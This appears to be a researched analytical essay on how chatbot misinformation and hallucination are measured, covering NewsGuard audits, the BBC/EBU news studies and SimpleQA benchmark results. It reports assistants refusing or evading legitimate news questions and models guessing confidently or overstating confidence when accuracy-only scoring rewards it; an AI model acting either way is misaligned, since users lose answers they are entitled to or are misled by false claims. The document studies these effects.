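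The August 2024 baseline is also unusually low. Its false-claim rate of 18 percent ties with September's as the lowest of the eleven audits, while August 2025 has the second highest. A comparison that starts from such a low result will tend to show a rise even if nothing lasting has changed.

The false-claim rate rose from 20 to 35 percent between July and August 2025, almost as much as in the whole year to that August. The forced-answer error rate went from at most 25 percent to exactly 35 percent, so by the same test the chatbots got worse by at least 10 points. Ten leading chatbots are unlikely to have lost that much knowledge in a month. The test accounts for the prompts that chatbots decline, but it is valid only if the prompts in both audits are equally hard, and these probably were not.

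### What else changed between editions

Each edition uses new claims, and NewsGuard's own commentary shows how much this can affect the results. NewsGuard's *September 2024 -- AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2024) attributes that month's improvement largely to false claims on "unusually high-profile topics" that others had widely debunked online. NewsGuard blamed "a high percentage of false information" in June 2025 on a surge of breaking news, including the Israel-Iran war and the shooting of two Minnesota lawmakers. When the rate fell in July, NewsGuard suggested that a quieter month had given fact-checkers time to catch up.

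The explanation fits July better than June. June's false-claim rate was 28.5 percent, almost the same as April's 28.2 percent, and its error rate among answers was slightly lower than April's. NewsGuard explained the lower rates of September 2024 and July 2025 partly by the choice of claims. But when the rate rose by 15 points in August 2025, it attributed the year's increase to web search. Harder claims could also have contributed to the August rise.

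*AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes research by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and others in which models rejected 93 percent of false narratives that at least one certified fact-checker had addressed, and 76 percent of those that none had. The same chatbots could therefore look about 17 points better in a month when every claim already had a fact-check than in a month when none did. NewsGuard's months will not differ that completely, but the August-to-August rise was also 17 points.

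The set of chatbots also changed. In March 2025 NewsGuard audited eleven, the original ten plus China's DeepSeek, and it returned to ten for the anniversary edition in August. DeepSeek's removal can explain little of the rise that month. The eleven chatbots gave about 66 false responses in July. Even if none of those came from DeepSeek, the other ten had a false-claim rate of only 22 percent, so their rate rose by at least 13 points between July and August.

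Replacing one of the ten chatbots could matter more, because they differ so much. In the first audit, according to IDM, the worst chatbot repeated false claims 70 percent of the time and the best 6.67 percent. The worst gave 21 of the 90 false responses. If a second copy of the best chatbot had replaced it, the combined rate would have been about 24 percent instead of 30.

The products on the list also kept their names while their models changed. In its April 2025 edition, NewsGuard noted three launches that month: OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a research feature for Google's Gemini, and new research capabilities from Anthropic. It found "no overall progress". The fail rate was the same as in March, but there were nine fewer false responses and nine more non-responses among the 330. The false-claim rate alone would have shown a small improvement.

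### Special editions that do not belong in the series

The table has no rows for January, February or May 2025. In its January 2025 multilingual edition, NewsGuard tested the ten chatbots in seven languages and found failure rates above 50 percent in Russian and Chinese. Adding those results to a series of English-language audits would mix the effect of language with any change over time.

In its May 2025 audit, NewsGuard tested only claims spread by the Pravda network. It reported a fail rate of 24 percent but did not separate false claims from non-responses, so readers cannot calculate the error rate among answers.

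NewsGuard had already published a separate audit of 15 Pravda claims in early March. infoDOCKET (2025), a news site for librarians, reports the results as 33.55 percent false, 18.22 percent non-response and 48.22 percent debunk. The fail rate on Pravda claims was about 52 percent in March and 24 percent in May. Even if every failure in May was a false claim, the false-claim rate had dropped by more than 9 points. Developers may have acted on the March findings, or the May claims may have been easier or better known by then. Either way, including the May edition in the monthly series would produce a sudden improvement partly or wholly due to the change of subject.

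### How much a single month can vary by chance

If the 300 responses in August 2025 were independent draws, the usual formula for the standard error of a proportion, the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, would give 2.75 percentage points. The 95 percent interval for the false-claim rate would then be 35 percent plus or minus about 5 points. But the responses are not independent, since 30 of them concern each claim. A claim that every chatbot repeats in all three prompt styles adds 10 points to the month's rate by itself.

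Survey statisticians handle this with a formula by Leslie Kish, which *GYROval* (2026), a paper on measuring the cultural values of language models, cites for the same purpose:

design effect = 1 + *ρ*(*m* − 1)

Here *m* is the number of responses per claim and *ρ* is the within-claim correlation. The correlation is zero if responses about the same claim are no more alike than responses about different claims, and one if all responses about a claim are the same. The design effect is the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance.

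With *m* = 30 and an assumed *ρ* of 0.1, the design effect is 3.9. The 300 responses then carry about as much information as 77 independent ones, and the interval widens from about ±5 to about ±11 points. The interval for the August 2025 result becomes 24 to 46 percent.

NewsGuard does not publish results for each claim, so outsiders cannot calculate the correlation directly to check the assumed value of 0.1. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a rough guide from three benchmarks with grouped questions, tested on models from Anthropic. Allowing for the groups made the standard error 1.10 times as large on RACE-H, a reading test, 1.88 times as large on MGSM, which has the same mathematics problems in many languages, and 3.05 times as large on DROP, another reading test. By Kish's formula, these ratios imply correlations of roughly 0.09, 0.28 and 0.54. The assumed 0.1 is near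 the low end of this range, but Miller's figures concern one model at a time, and ten different chatbots should agree with each other less than a model agrees with itself.

The spread of the monthly results provides another check on the within-claim correlation of 0.1. If every response were independent and the true false-claim rate never changed, the standard deviation of the eleven monthly rates would be about 2.5 points. With a correlation of 0.1, it would be about 5. The actual figure is 7.0, which would require a correlation of about 0.22. That estimate is rough because it comes from only eleven editions and attributes all the variation to chance in the choice of claims, when some of it must come from changes in the chatbots. Still, it gives no reason to think 0.1 is too high.

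The difference between two months' results is more uncertain than either result alone, because both have sampling error. The table gives 95 percent intervals for the headline finding, the 17-point rise from August to August.

| Within-claim correlation | Interval for the rise |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent responses) | 10 to 24 points |
| 0.1 | 3 to 31 points |
| 0.22 | −2 to 36 points |

The interval includes zero once the correlation exceeds about 0.17, so whether the published figures show any rise depends on the correlation, which only NewsGuard can calculate. The evidence for the 10-point fall from July to July is weaker still, because its interval already includes zero at a correlation of 0.1.

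Even these intervals are probably too narrow. Formulas of this kind are reliable with many groups, and *GYROval* cites a common minimum of about 50, but a NewsGuard edition has ten. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated small evaluations with known true scores and found that the standard intervals contained the true score less often than they should. With grouped questions, this happened even when the formula allowed for the grouping. They recommend Bayesian methods instead. A simpler partial remedy is to use the *t* distribution for ten groups, which widens the August 2025 interval from ±11 points to ±12.

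The calculation also treats the ten claims as a random sample from a larger pool, but NewsGuard's analysts choose them, and no formula accounts for a change in how they choose.

Averaging over editions reduces the problem because it includes more claims, about 60 in 2024 and 50 in 2025. The average false-claim rate changed by 2 points, with a margin of ±6 at a correlation of 0.1, so there is no good evidence that it rose or fell. The evidence for an increase in debunks is stronger, because the 13-point rise has a margin of ±7 at the same correlation and ±9 at a correlation of 0.22.

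### Why other researchers get different results

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, ran their own test after NewsGuard's March 2025 audit of Pravda claims. On April 22, they put 13 prompts, five of them from NewsGuard's report, to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern, using four separate instances of each chatbot in each city. Of the 416 responses, 21, or 5 percent, supported the disinformation, compared with the third that NewsGuard had reported.

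They criticize NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts or its coding scheme, for using obscure prompts designed to get around safety filters, and for grouping responses that flagged a claim as disinformation with responses that repeated it. NewsGuard's rules distinguish responses that label the claim as misinformation from those that only add a caveat, but outsiders cannot check how its analysts applied this distinction without seeing the responses.

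The two results are less contradictory than they look. Alyukov and colleagues tested four chatbots rather than ten, and three of their prompts concerned broad claims that reputable media had already widely debunked. They also recorded only whether each response supported the disinformation, so a non-answer counts the same as a refutation, and their 5 percent cannot be turned into an error rate among answers.

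Random variation in the chatbots' wording explains little of the gap. When Alyukov and colleagues repeated a prompt, three of the four chatbots changed their verdict in only 3 to 4 percent of comparisons, and Gemini in 17 percent. If this is typical, putting the same ten claims to the same chatbots more often would steady NewsGuard's monthly rates only a little, and much less than adding claims would.

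NewsGuard has a general reply on replications. It says that a repeat weeks or months later will probably give different results for three reasons:

- New debunks and reliable reporting appear, and the chatbots begin to cite them.
- Results vary with the user's subscription, location, language and earlier conversations.
- Companies regularly adjust their models and safeguards.

NewsGuard says that such differences are "not evidence that the audit was flawed" and that it has given researchers newer false narratives and prompts on request.

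This is a fair answer to someone who repeats an old audit and finds fewer falsehoods. But the first two reasons are unrelated to changes in chatbots' reliability, and they also apply to NewsGuard's own comparisons. If the amount of reliable reporting on a claim can change a result within weeks, then two audits a year apart can give different results because their claims had different amounts of reporting. This weakens the evidence for the trend that NewsGuard draws from them.

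### The quarterly audits of 2026

NewsGuard has since moved to quarterly audits. *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026) tested eleven chatbots, including DeepSeek and ChatGPT running GPT-5.2, on ten false claims and found that they repeated the claims more than 28 percent of the time. The May 2026 edition tested the same eleven chatbots on ten claims, but its announcement gives no results. NewsGuard appears to have published no later edition.

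The January result is close to 27 percent, the average of the eleven monthly editions. August 2025 therefore looks more like a bad month than part of a steady worsening, though a fall of 6 or 7 points from 35 percent is well within the sampling error.

The January announcement doesn't include a non-response rate or a debunk rate, so readers cannot tell whether the chatbots had improved since August 2025 or had started declining prompts again. Their error rate among answers fell from 35 percent to a little over 28 percent if they still answered everything in January, but it did not fall at all if they declined about a fifth of the prompts. Leaving sampling error aside, the forced-answer error rate is certain to have improved only if non-responses were below 6 or 7 percent.

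### The NPR test of August 2026

NPR's test with NewsGuard in August 2026 was designed differently. According to Abu-Fadel, two NewsGuard researchers, Isis Blachez and Ines Chomnalez, wrote 30 questions based on false narratives that China, Iran and Russia had promoted between December 2025 and July 2026. One question was why Ukraine had bombed the Kyiv-Pechersk Lavra monastery, which Russia had in fact shelled. NPR then put the questions to six chatbots and four search engines.

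The chatbots debunked the narratives about three quarters of the time and failed to challenge them in 12 of 180 responses, or 7 percent. The search engines failed on 18 of 120 results pages, or 15 percent. NPR counted a search as a failure if the relevant links on the first page offered only false information. The searches also produced 62 AI summaries. Google's appeared for all but three questions and were mostly right, while Bing's appeared for fewer than half and mostly failed. Google objected that many of the supposed failures still gave useful context and links, and that the questions were "rare."

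NPR's 7 percent and the rate of more than 28 percent that NewsGuard had found seven months earlier, in January, come from different tests, so comparing them doesn't show whether chatbots improved. NPR used six chatbots instead of eleven and only foreign propaganda, some of it eight months old, which had given fact-checkers time to respond. Its questions also had to work in a search engine, so presumably none told the chatbot to write propaganda, while a third of NewsGuard's usual prompts try to produce misinformation. The 7 percent counts failures to challenge a narrative, and about 18 percent of responses were neither debunks nor failures. Even if all of those were non-answers, the error rate among answers would be only about 8 percent, so a change in the answer rate cannot explain the gap.

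If each of NPR's 30 questions concerned a different narrative, its design has one statistical advantage over NewsGuard's. There would be only six responses per narrative, so at a correlation of 0.1 the design effect would be 1.5, compared with 3.9 for NewsGuard. NPR's 180 responses would then carry as much information as 120 independent ones, while the 300 responses in a monthly NewsGuard audit carry as much as 77.

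## The BBC and EBU studies, where refusals and errors fell together

Public broadcasters ran two studies of how chatbots answer questions about the news. Chatbots again refused less often in the second study, but this time the share of faulty responses also fell. The BBC ran the first study alone and published it in February 2025. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public service media, joined the BBC for the second, published in October 2025. Between the BBC's two sets of results, the share of responses with a significant problem fell from 51 to 37 percent, and the number of refusals fell from 13 to one.

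### How the studies worked

In *Most generative AI responses based on news content contain inaccuracies*, Tobitt (2025) reports that the BBC put 100 questions about the news to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in December 2024. It asked them to use BBC News sources where possible and lifted its usual block on their access to its websites. BBC journalists who knew the topics then rated the responses.

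BBC/EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) describes the second round, in which 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 "core" questions to the same four assistants in 14 languages. The questions came from audience searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" Unlike NewsGuard's prompts, they were not meant to provoke mistakes. Some broadcasters added "custom" questions about national or local news. In all, 271 journalists rated 3,062 responses without knowing which assistant had produced them.

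The journalists checked for problems with accuracy, sourcing, and context, for opinion confused with fact, and for editorializing that a reader might attribute to the broadcaster. They marked a problem as significant if it had a material effect. An inaccuracy, for example, was significant if it could materially mislead the reader. A response with one significant problem of any kind counts toward the headline rate, so an accurate response with no links to its sources can count as much as a false one.

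Both rounds exclude refusals from the calculation. In the first, journalists rated responses to all questions the systems "attempted to answer", according to Research Live's *BBC research finds ‘significant issues’ over accuracy of AI responses*. In the second, the researchers removed refusals before calculating any percentages. The published figures are therefore error rates among answers, counting any significant issue as an error.

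### The 45 percent and the 37 percent

The second study's best-known result is that 45 percent of responses had a significant issue. That figure covers 2,709 responses to the core questions from all 22 broadcasters. The first round has no equivalent figure, because only the BBC took part.

The fall from 51 to 37 percent is for the BBC alone, based on 362 responses in the first round and 237 in the second. To enlarge the second sample, the researchers added the BBC's custom questions, such as why Birmingham's bin men had gone on strike. Each broadcaster rated about 120 core responses, so about half of the BBC's 237 must have come from custom questions.

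Comparing the 45 percent with the first round's 51 gives an improvement of only 6 points. DW, the German international broadcaster and a participant in the study, reported "some minor improvement" since the BBC's earlier work. heise's *European Broadcasting Union* gives both the 45 percent and the fall from 51 to 37 but doesn't explain that the second comparison covers only the BBC, so readers could easily conclude that the same study produced two different results.

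Gemini accounts for most of the 8-point gap between the 45 percent rate across all broadcasters and the 37 percent rate in the BBC's own sample. Across all broadcasters, 76 percent of Gemini's responses had a significant issue, compared with 37 percent for Copilot, 36 for ChatGPT and 30 for Perplexity. Without Gemini, the overall figure would be about 34 percent. In the BBC's sample, only about half of Gemini's responses had a significant issue, while the rates for the other three assistants were close to their international averages.

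Gemini had trouble with sourcing. It gave no link to any specific content in 42 percent of its responses, and in 54 percent it made claims about its sources that were wrong or impossible to check, such as "according to RTVE and other sources" with no link to RTVE, the Spanish broadcaster. No other assistant did this in more than 4 percent of its responses. BBC/EBU suggest that Gemini may have been reacting to the instruction at the start of each prompt to use a particular broadcaster's sources. If so, part of the 45 percent depends on how the researchers worded their prompts.

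On general accuracy, Gemini had the fewest significant issues of the four, with 94 in 675 responses, or 14 percent, while the others ranged from 16 to 20 percent. A reader who takes the 45 percent as a rate of false answers will therefore overstate the problem and rank the assistants wrongly. The closest figure to a false-claim rate is the 20 percent of responses with significant accuracy issues, which include misquotations.

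### How far refusals could have moved the rate

The size of a change in the answer rate limits how much it can directly affect the error figures. Suppose a system keeps all its old answers and also answers an additional share *Δ* of the prompts, getting a proportion *d* of these wrong. Its false-claim rate then rises by *Δ* × *d*, which can't be less than zero or more than *Δ*. Its error rate among answers, *e*, changes by

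*Δ* × (*d* − *e*) / (new answer rate)

This can be positive or negative, but it is smaller than *Δ* if the system ends up answering nearly everything.

In NewsGuard's August comparison, *Δ* was 31 points, more than enough to account for the whole rise in false claims. In the BBC's comparison, the refusal rate fell from 3.5 percent (13 refusals beside 362 rated responses) to 0.4 percent (one beside 237), so *Δ* was only about 3 points. By the formula, the additional answers could have lowered the 51 percent by at most 1.6 points if none had significant issues, or raised it by at most 1.5 if all did, so they cannot explain the 14-point fall.

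If the refused questions were harder than average, answering them would have raised the error rate, and the underlying improvement would be slightly larger than 14 points. But these refusals may have had little to do with difficulty, because BBC/EBU attribute them to the developers' guardrails. When the Norwegian broadcaster NRK asked Copilot about a doctor accused of abusing patients, one of the biggest stories in Norway, Copilot replied that the topic was off-limits.

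How one counts the refusals also makes little difference:

| Treatment of refusals | First round | Second round | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out, as published | 51% | 37% | −14 points |
| Counted as free of significant issues | 49.3% | 37.0% | about −12 points |
| Counted as failures | 52.8% | 37.4% | about −15 points |

The second row works like a false-claim rate and the third like NewsGuard's fail rate. NewsGuard's August result rose or fell depending on which of those measures was used, but here the rate falls by at least 12 points on both. The table can also be used to bound the change if the assistants had answered every question. Even if they had answered all 13 refused questions well in the first round and the one refused question badly in the second, the rate would still have fallen by about 12 points.

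Refusals could have affected Gemini's results more, because it gave 12 of the 13 refusals in the first round and none in the second. If it was asked all 100 questions, its answer rate rose by about 12 points. Yet its accuracy improved more than any other assistant's, with significant issues falling from 46 to 25 percent of responses. Even if it had accurately answered all 12 questions it refused in the first round, about 40 percent of its responses would still have had significant issues.

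The studies count only outright refusals as non-answers, so the journalists rated evasions as ordinary responses. In the first round, Gemini wrote that individuals must decide for themselves whether Lucy Letby, who had been convicted in court, was guilty. In the second, Copilot did not explain how Trump had calculated his tariffs when the Lithuanian broadcaster LRT asked. If the assistants evaded fewer questions in the second round, their answer rate rose by more than 3 points. Journalists would often mark an evasion down for missing context, so replacing evasions with proper answers could have contributed to the fall in errors. Neither study reports how common evasions were.

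### The authors' reading of the refusal rate

Across all broadcasters, the assistants refused 17 of 3,113 questions (0.5 percent) in the second round, down from 3 percent in the BBC's first round. The BBC and EBU take this as a sign that assistants have become more willing to answer, whether or not they can answer well. They say the decline "echoes" NewsGuard's finding, and sum up NewsGuard's explanation as "inaccuracy goes up when assistants try to answer all questions".

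Significant accuracy issues at the BBC fell from 31 to 25 percent of responses as refusals nearly disappeared, so the studies' own figures do not show errors rising as refusals fell. The change in refusals is also too small to account for much of the problem. At the first round's rate of 3 percent, the assistants would have refused about 93 of the 3,113 questions, 76 more than they did. Even if all 76 additional answers were bad, they would be far fewer than the roughly 1,200 responses to core questions that had a significant issue.

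The argument is stronger about the level of refusals than about the trend. Whether or not the refusal rate has changed, assistants that make significant accuracy errors in a fifth of their answers and decline only one question in 200 are probably answering many questions that they should not. One BBC journalist complained that Gemini would not give "a simple and accurate 'we don't know'". Gemini also told the Finnish broadcaster Yle that NASA astronauts had not been stuck in space, and suggested that the user might be thinking of a science fiction film. Two astronauts had in fact spent nine months there instead of a planned eight days.

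heise goes further than the authors and writes that the drop in refusals "proves" a tendency to give a poor answer rather than none. It can't prove this, because the two rounds used different questions and nobody compared an earlier refusal with a later answer to the same question. Nor do the broadcasters want the refusals back. A companion toolkit from BBC/EBU lists the refusal of legitimate news questions as a fault.

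### What else could explain the fall

Chance alone is unlikely to explain the overall fall, but it could explain the part that concerns accuracy. The margins below are 95 percent margins for the change, calculated as if the responses were independent.

| BBC responses with significant issues | First round | Second round | Change | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 51% | 37% | −14 points | ±8 |
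| Accuracy | 31% | 25% | −6 points | ±7 |
| Context | 22% | 13% | −9 points | ±6 |
| Opinion presented as fact | 12% | 3% | −9 points | ±4 |

Clustering matters less here than in NewsGuard's audits, because each question has at most four responses, while each NewsGuard claim has 30. With a within-question correlation of 0.1, the margin of error for the overall fall grows only from 8 to 9 points. However, the clearest gains are in context and the handling of opinion. An audit of false claims would measure accuracy, and the evidence that the assistants became more accurate is weak.

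The second round's questions may have been easier. Because the researchers had to coordinate 22 organizations, they chose the core questions further in advance, and BBC/EBU acknowledge that this probably meant fewer fast-moving stories, which assistants handle badly. Difficulty varied widely among the core questions. Excluding sourcing problems, 48 percent of responses about whether Trump was starting a trade war had a significant issue, compared with 9 percent of responses about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. For easier questions to explain the entire 14-point fall, more than a third of the set would have had to change from being as hard as the trade war question to as easy as the World Cup one. That would be a large shift, but a smaller one could have produced part of the fall.

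The BBC also changed which versions of the products it tested. In the first round, it used ChatGPT Enterprise, Copilot Pro, Perplexity Pro and the standard version of Gemini. In the second, it used the free version of each. ChatGPT ran on the same model, GPT-4o, both times, and its accuracy did not improve. If the paid products were better than the free ones, comparing like with like would have shown a larger gain. Because the versions differed, the BBC did not measure how any one product changed over those six months.

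A change in how strictly raters judged the responses is harder to rule out. In the second round, the share of responses with a significant issue ranged from 26 percent at one broadcaster to 67 percent at another, although all used the same core questions and four assistants. Language and the availability of sources probably explain some of this, but BBC/EBU consider differences in how organizations applied the scale a likely contributor. Comparing only the BBC's own results across rounds reduces this problem, but its journalists could have applied the scale differently the second time. In the second round, staff also checked that every issue marked as significant was supported by evidence and correctly classified. This tends to lower the count, because it looks for issues that raters overstated rather than ones they missed. If the first round had no equivalent check, some of the fall is due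 to the new procedure.

The share of BBC responses with any issue, significant or not, would help test whether the BBC's raters had merely become more lenient about what was significant. In the first round, that share was 91 percent. If only the raters' leniency had changed, responses would have moved from "significant issues" to "some issues", and the share would have stayed about the same. BBC/EBU give 81 percent for the second round, but that covers all the broadcasters, and they don't report a separate figure for the BBC.

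A third round could show whether the improvement was real and whether it lasted. In *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), the press release for the second study, the EBU said it was looking for ways to continue the research "on a rolling basis", but it does not appear to have published another round since. In July 2026, the EBU called for stricter rules on AI companies at a United Nations event in Geneva. Advanced Television's report on that call, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), still cited the 45 percent figure from October 2025, which was based on responses that were by then more than a year old.

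## Factual question benchmarks across model generations

The chatbots that NewsGuard and the broadcasters tested declined fewer prompts over time, but on benchmarks of factual knowledge, some newer models decline far more questions than the models they replaced. Their share of false answers has also dropped steeply. Every model gets the same benchmark questions, so differences in question difficulty cannot explain these changes, though they might explain changes in NewsGuard's audits.

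### How SimpleQA grades answers

OpenAI released SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions, in October 2024. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, explain that human trainers wrote each question to have a single answer that should not change over time. The trainers kept a question only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI's models was wrong. The benchmark is therefore hard by design, and a high error rate on it does not mean a model gets most everyday questions wrong.

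Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3 percent of the questions in SimpleQA are faulty. For *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cut the set to 1,000 questions to remove wrong reference answers and duplicates and to even out the mix of topics. Scores on the two sets therefore do not belong in one series.

A language model compares each response with the reference answer and grades it as correct, incorrect or not attempted. A response that includes a false claim is graded incorrect, even if the claim is hedged. In an example from OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024), a response gets no credit because it names the right footballer but adds that another player may have scored too. The "not attempted" grade covers vague answers as well as abstentions such as "I don't know". If the reference answer is 120,000, for example, the grading instructions classify "around 100k" as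 not attempted.

Wei and colleagues use these grades to calculate the share of all questions answered correctly, *C*, and the share of attempted questions answered correctly, which is one minus the error rate among answers. Their F-score is the harmonic mean of the two, which equals 2*C* / (1 + *a*), where *a* is the answer rate.

Models with similar F-scores can differ widely in how often they decline to answer and how often they are wrong. GPT-4o scored 38.4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 35.0, but GPT-4o declined 1 percent of the questions and got 60.8 percent wrong, while Claude declined 35 percent and got 36.1 percent wrong.

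The F-score also rewards guessing. Wei and colleagues point out that guessing always helps when a model is more than 50 percent likely to be right. It can also help at lower odds, because one more answer raises the expected F-score whenever its chance of being right exceeds half the current F-score. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that threshold was 17.5 percent. Wei and colleagues suggest subtracting a fixed penalty for each wrong answer, which fixes this problem but requires someone to choose the penalty.

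### OpenAI's comparison of two small models

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares SimpleQA results for o4-mini and a newer model, GPT-5-thinking-mini, to show how accuracy can mislead. The table also includes o1-mini, an earlier small model that Wei and colleagues tested.

| SimpleQA | o1-mini | o4-mini | GPT-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 8.1% | 24% | 22% |
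| False | 63.4% | 75% | 26% |
| Non-answer | 28.5% | 1% | 52% |
| Error rate among answers | 88.7% | 75.8% | 54.2% |

The false-claim rate rose by 12 points from o1-mini to o4-mini, even though o4-mini answered three times as many questions correctly. It then fell by 49 points from o4-mini to GPT-5-thinking-mini, while the share of correct answers slipped from 24 to 22 percent. Someone who followed only the false-claim rate would conclude that o4-mini was worse than o1-mini and that GPT-5-thinking-mini was a major improvement.

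In 2024, OpenAI suggested that its o1 models declined more questions than GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini because reasoning helped them recognize what they didn't know. But o4-mini also reasons before answering, and it declined almost no questions.

By the midpoint method, about 33 points of the 49-point drop in the error rate from o4-mini to GPT-5-thinking-mini come from answering fewer questions, and the other 16 come from getting a smaller share of those answers wrong. If both models had answered every question, GPT-5-thinking-mini would have got between 26 and 78 percent wrong, and o4-mini between 75 and 76 percent. GPT-5-thinking-mini could therefore have been much more accurate than o4-mini or slightly less accurate.

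Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) largely settled the matter in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* by running both models on SimpleQA again, first with the ordinary questions and then with an added instruction to make a best guess. They call the newer model GPT-5-mini.

| | GPT-5-mini, ordinary prompt | GPT-5-mini, told to guess | o4-mini, ordinary prompt | o4-mini, told to guess |
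|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 16.0% | 21.8% | 20.6% | 20.2% |
| False | 20.8% | 76.7% | 76.8% | 79.3% |
| Non-answer | 63.2% | 1.5% | 2.6% | 0.4% |

With the ordinary prompt, GPT-5-mini's false-claim rate is 56 percentage points lower than o4-mini's. When both models have to guess, the gap shrinks to under 3 points. GPT-5-mini can answer slightly more of these questions correctly, and the difference is statistically significant, but it explains almost none of the drop in false answers.

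The newer model, GPT-5-mini, is much better at choosing which questions to answer. About 43 percent of the answers it gave freely were correct, compared with roughly 9 percent of those it added when instructed to answer, assuming the instruction didn't change its other answers. This selectivity benefits users, but it isn't a gain in knowledge, and without the instruction the model withheld about a quarter of the correct answers it was able to give.

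A model's answer rate can also vary widely between tests. GPT-5-mini answered 37 percent of the questions in the rerun and 48 percent in OpenAI's table, but it answered 96.5 percent of the PopQA questions when Zong and colleagues used a plain prompt.

### Why scoring by accuracy rewards guessing

OpenAI published its comparison alongside *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), which argues that benchmarks teach models to guess. The paper starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. It proves that a pretrained model's rate of false statements is at least about twice its error rate at the simpler task of telling valid statements from invalid ones. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that a model could learn. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a pretrained model should get at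 least 20 percent of birthdays wrong, even if the data contain no errors.

Later training could teach the model to decline such questions. Kalai and colleagues think this has not fully worked because of how developers measure progress. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right therefore earns *p* points on average. Even a random birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so declining is never the best choice.

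Developers use these scores to choose among training data, designs and finished models, which favors models that guess. Kalai and colleagues examined ten prominent benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, grades responses on a ten-point scale, but under its instructions "I don't know" could score lower than a fair answer that contains factual errors.

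Their remedy is to tell the model in the prompt to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold *t*. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *t* / (1 − *t*) points. A guess with probability *p* of being right then has an expected score of

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t* / (1 − *t*)

which is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. Declining is therefore the best policy below the threshold and answering is the best policy above it.

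With a threshold of 75 percent, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75 / 0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 paper gives 2, evidently a slip, since the 2026 version has 3.) If a model is 60 percent sure, its expected score for answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3, or −0.6 points. If it is 80 percent sure, the expected score is 0.2.

Penalizing wrong answers changes the ranking of o4-mini and the newer GPT-5-thinking-mini in OpenAI's comparison. With no penalty, o4-mini scores 24 points per hundred questions and GPT-5-thinking-mini scores 22. With a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50 percent, o4-mini scores −51 and GPT-5-thinking-mini scores −4. Both are below the zero a model would score by declining every question. GPT-5-thinking-mini ranks higher at any penalty above about 0.04 points.

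Some school and university entrance exams have long penalized wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues add that the prompt should state the penalty, and that developers should build it into the benchmarks they already use instead of creating separate tests for hallucination. If the penalty is hidden, a high one favors cautious models and a low one favors models that guess more. If the prompt states the penalty, a single model could do best at every penalty level.

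### The 2026 version of the argument

In the version published in *Nature* in April 2026, Kalai and colleagues call a question that states its scoring an "open rubric" question. They also add an experiment to test whether scoring would encourage a developer to adopt a simple safeguard. Each of four models answered every SimpleQA question twice, then checked whether its two answers agreed, and declined to answer if they did not. The shares of false answers below are calculated from rounded published scores, so they could be off by about a point.

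| | Correct, before → after | False, before → after | Correct when told to guess, no safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 71% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 50% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 46% |

The false-claim rate fell by about two thirds for three of the models, although the models had not changed. In a year-over-year audit, this drop would look like the result of a new model generation. But all four models lost accuracy, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject the safeguard.

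When Kalai and colleagues stated the scoring in the prompt, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty they tried, including zero. Declining made no sense without a penalty, so at zero they instead had the model pick the better of its two answers. The improvement at zero therefore shows that a second attempt helps, but not that declining no longer lowers accuracy.

The last column shows that accuracy depends on the answer rate. Grok 4 leads Claude Opus 4.5 by 12 points with ordinary prompts but by only 3 when both have to guess. Much of the apparent difference in knowledge therefore came from how often each model answered.

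### Objections

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points to another reason models guess besides benchmarks, which is training on human preferences. People often rate a confident, fluent answer above a hedged one, so a model trained on their preferences would learn to sound sure even if every leaderboard penalized errors. Kalai and colleagues do not test whether new scoring rules would change what developers build. GPT-5-thinking-mini is a counterexample to the strongest reading of their argument, since it declined to answer half of SimpleQA's questions and OpenAI released it while accuracy still dominated the leaderboards. The argument also suits OpenAI, whose newer model scores lower than its older one on accuracy but higher under any penalty for errors.

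*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a more pessimistic view, based on a proof that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. OpenAI replies that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can decline to answer when it is unsure. The two positions are compatible because the proof limits how many questions a model can answer correctly, while the false-claim rate also depends on how many it tries to answer. For example, a model that declined every question would make no false claims, though it would be useless.

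A stated threshold also works only if a model can judge how likely it is to be correct. Wei and colleagues found in 2024 that models consistently overstated their confidence on SimpleQA. The problem persisted in 2026. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models in the *Nature* experiment scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have scored higher by declining every question.

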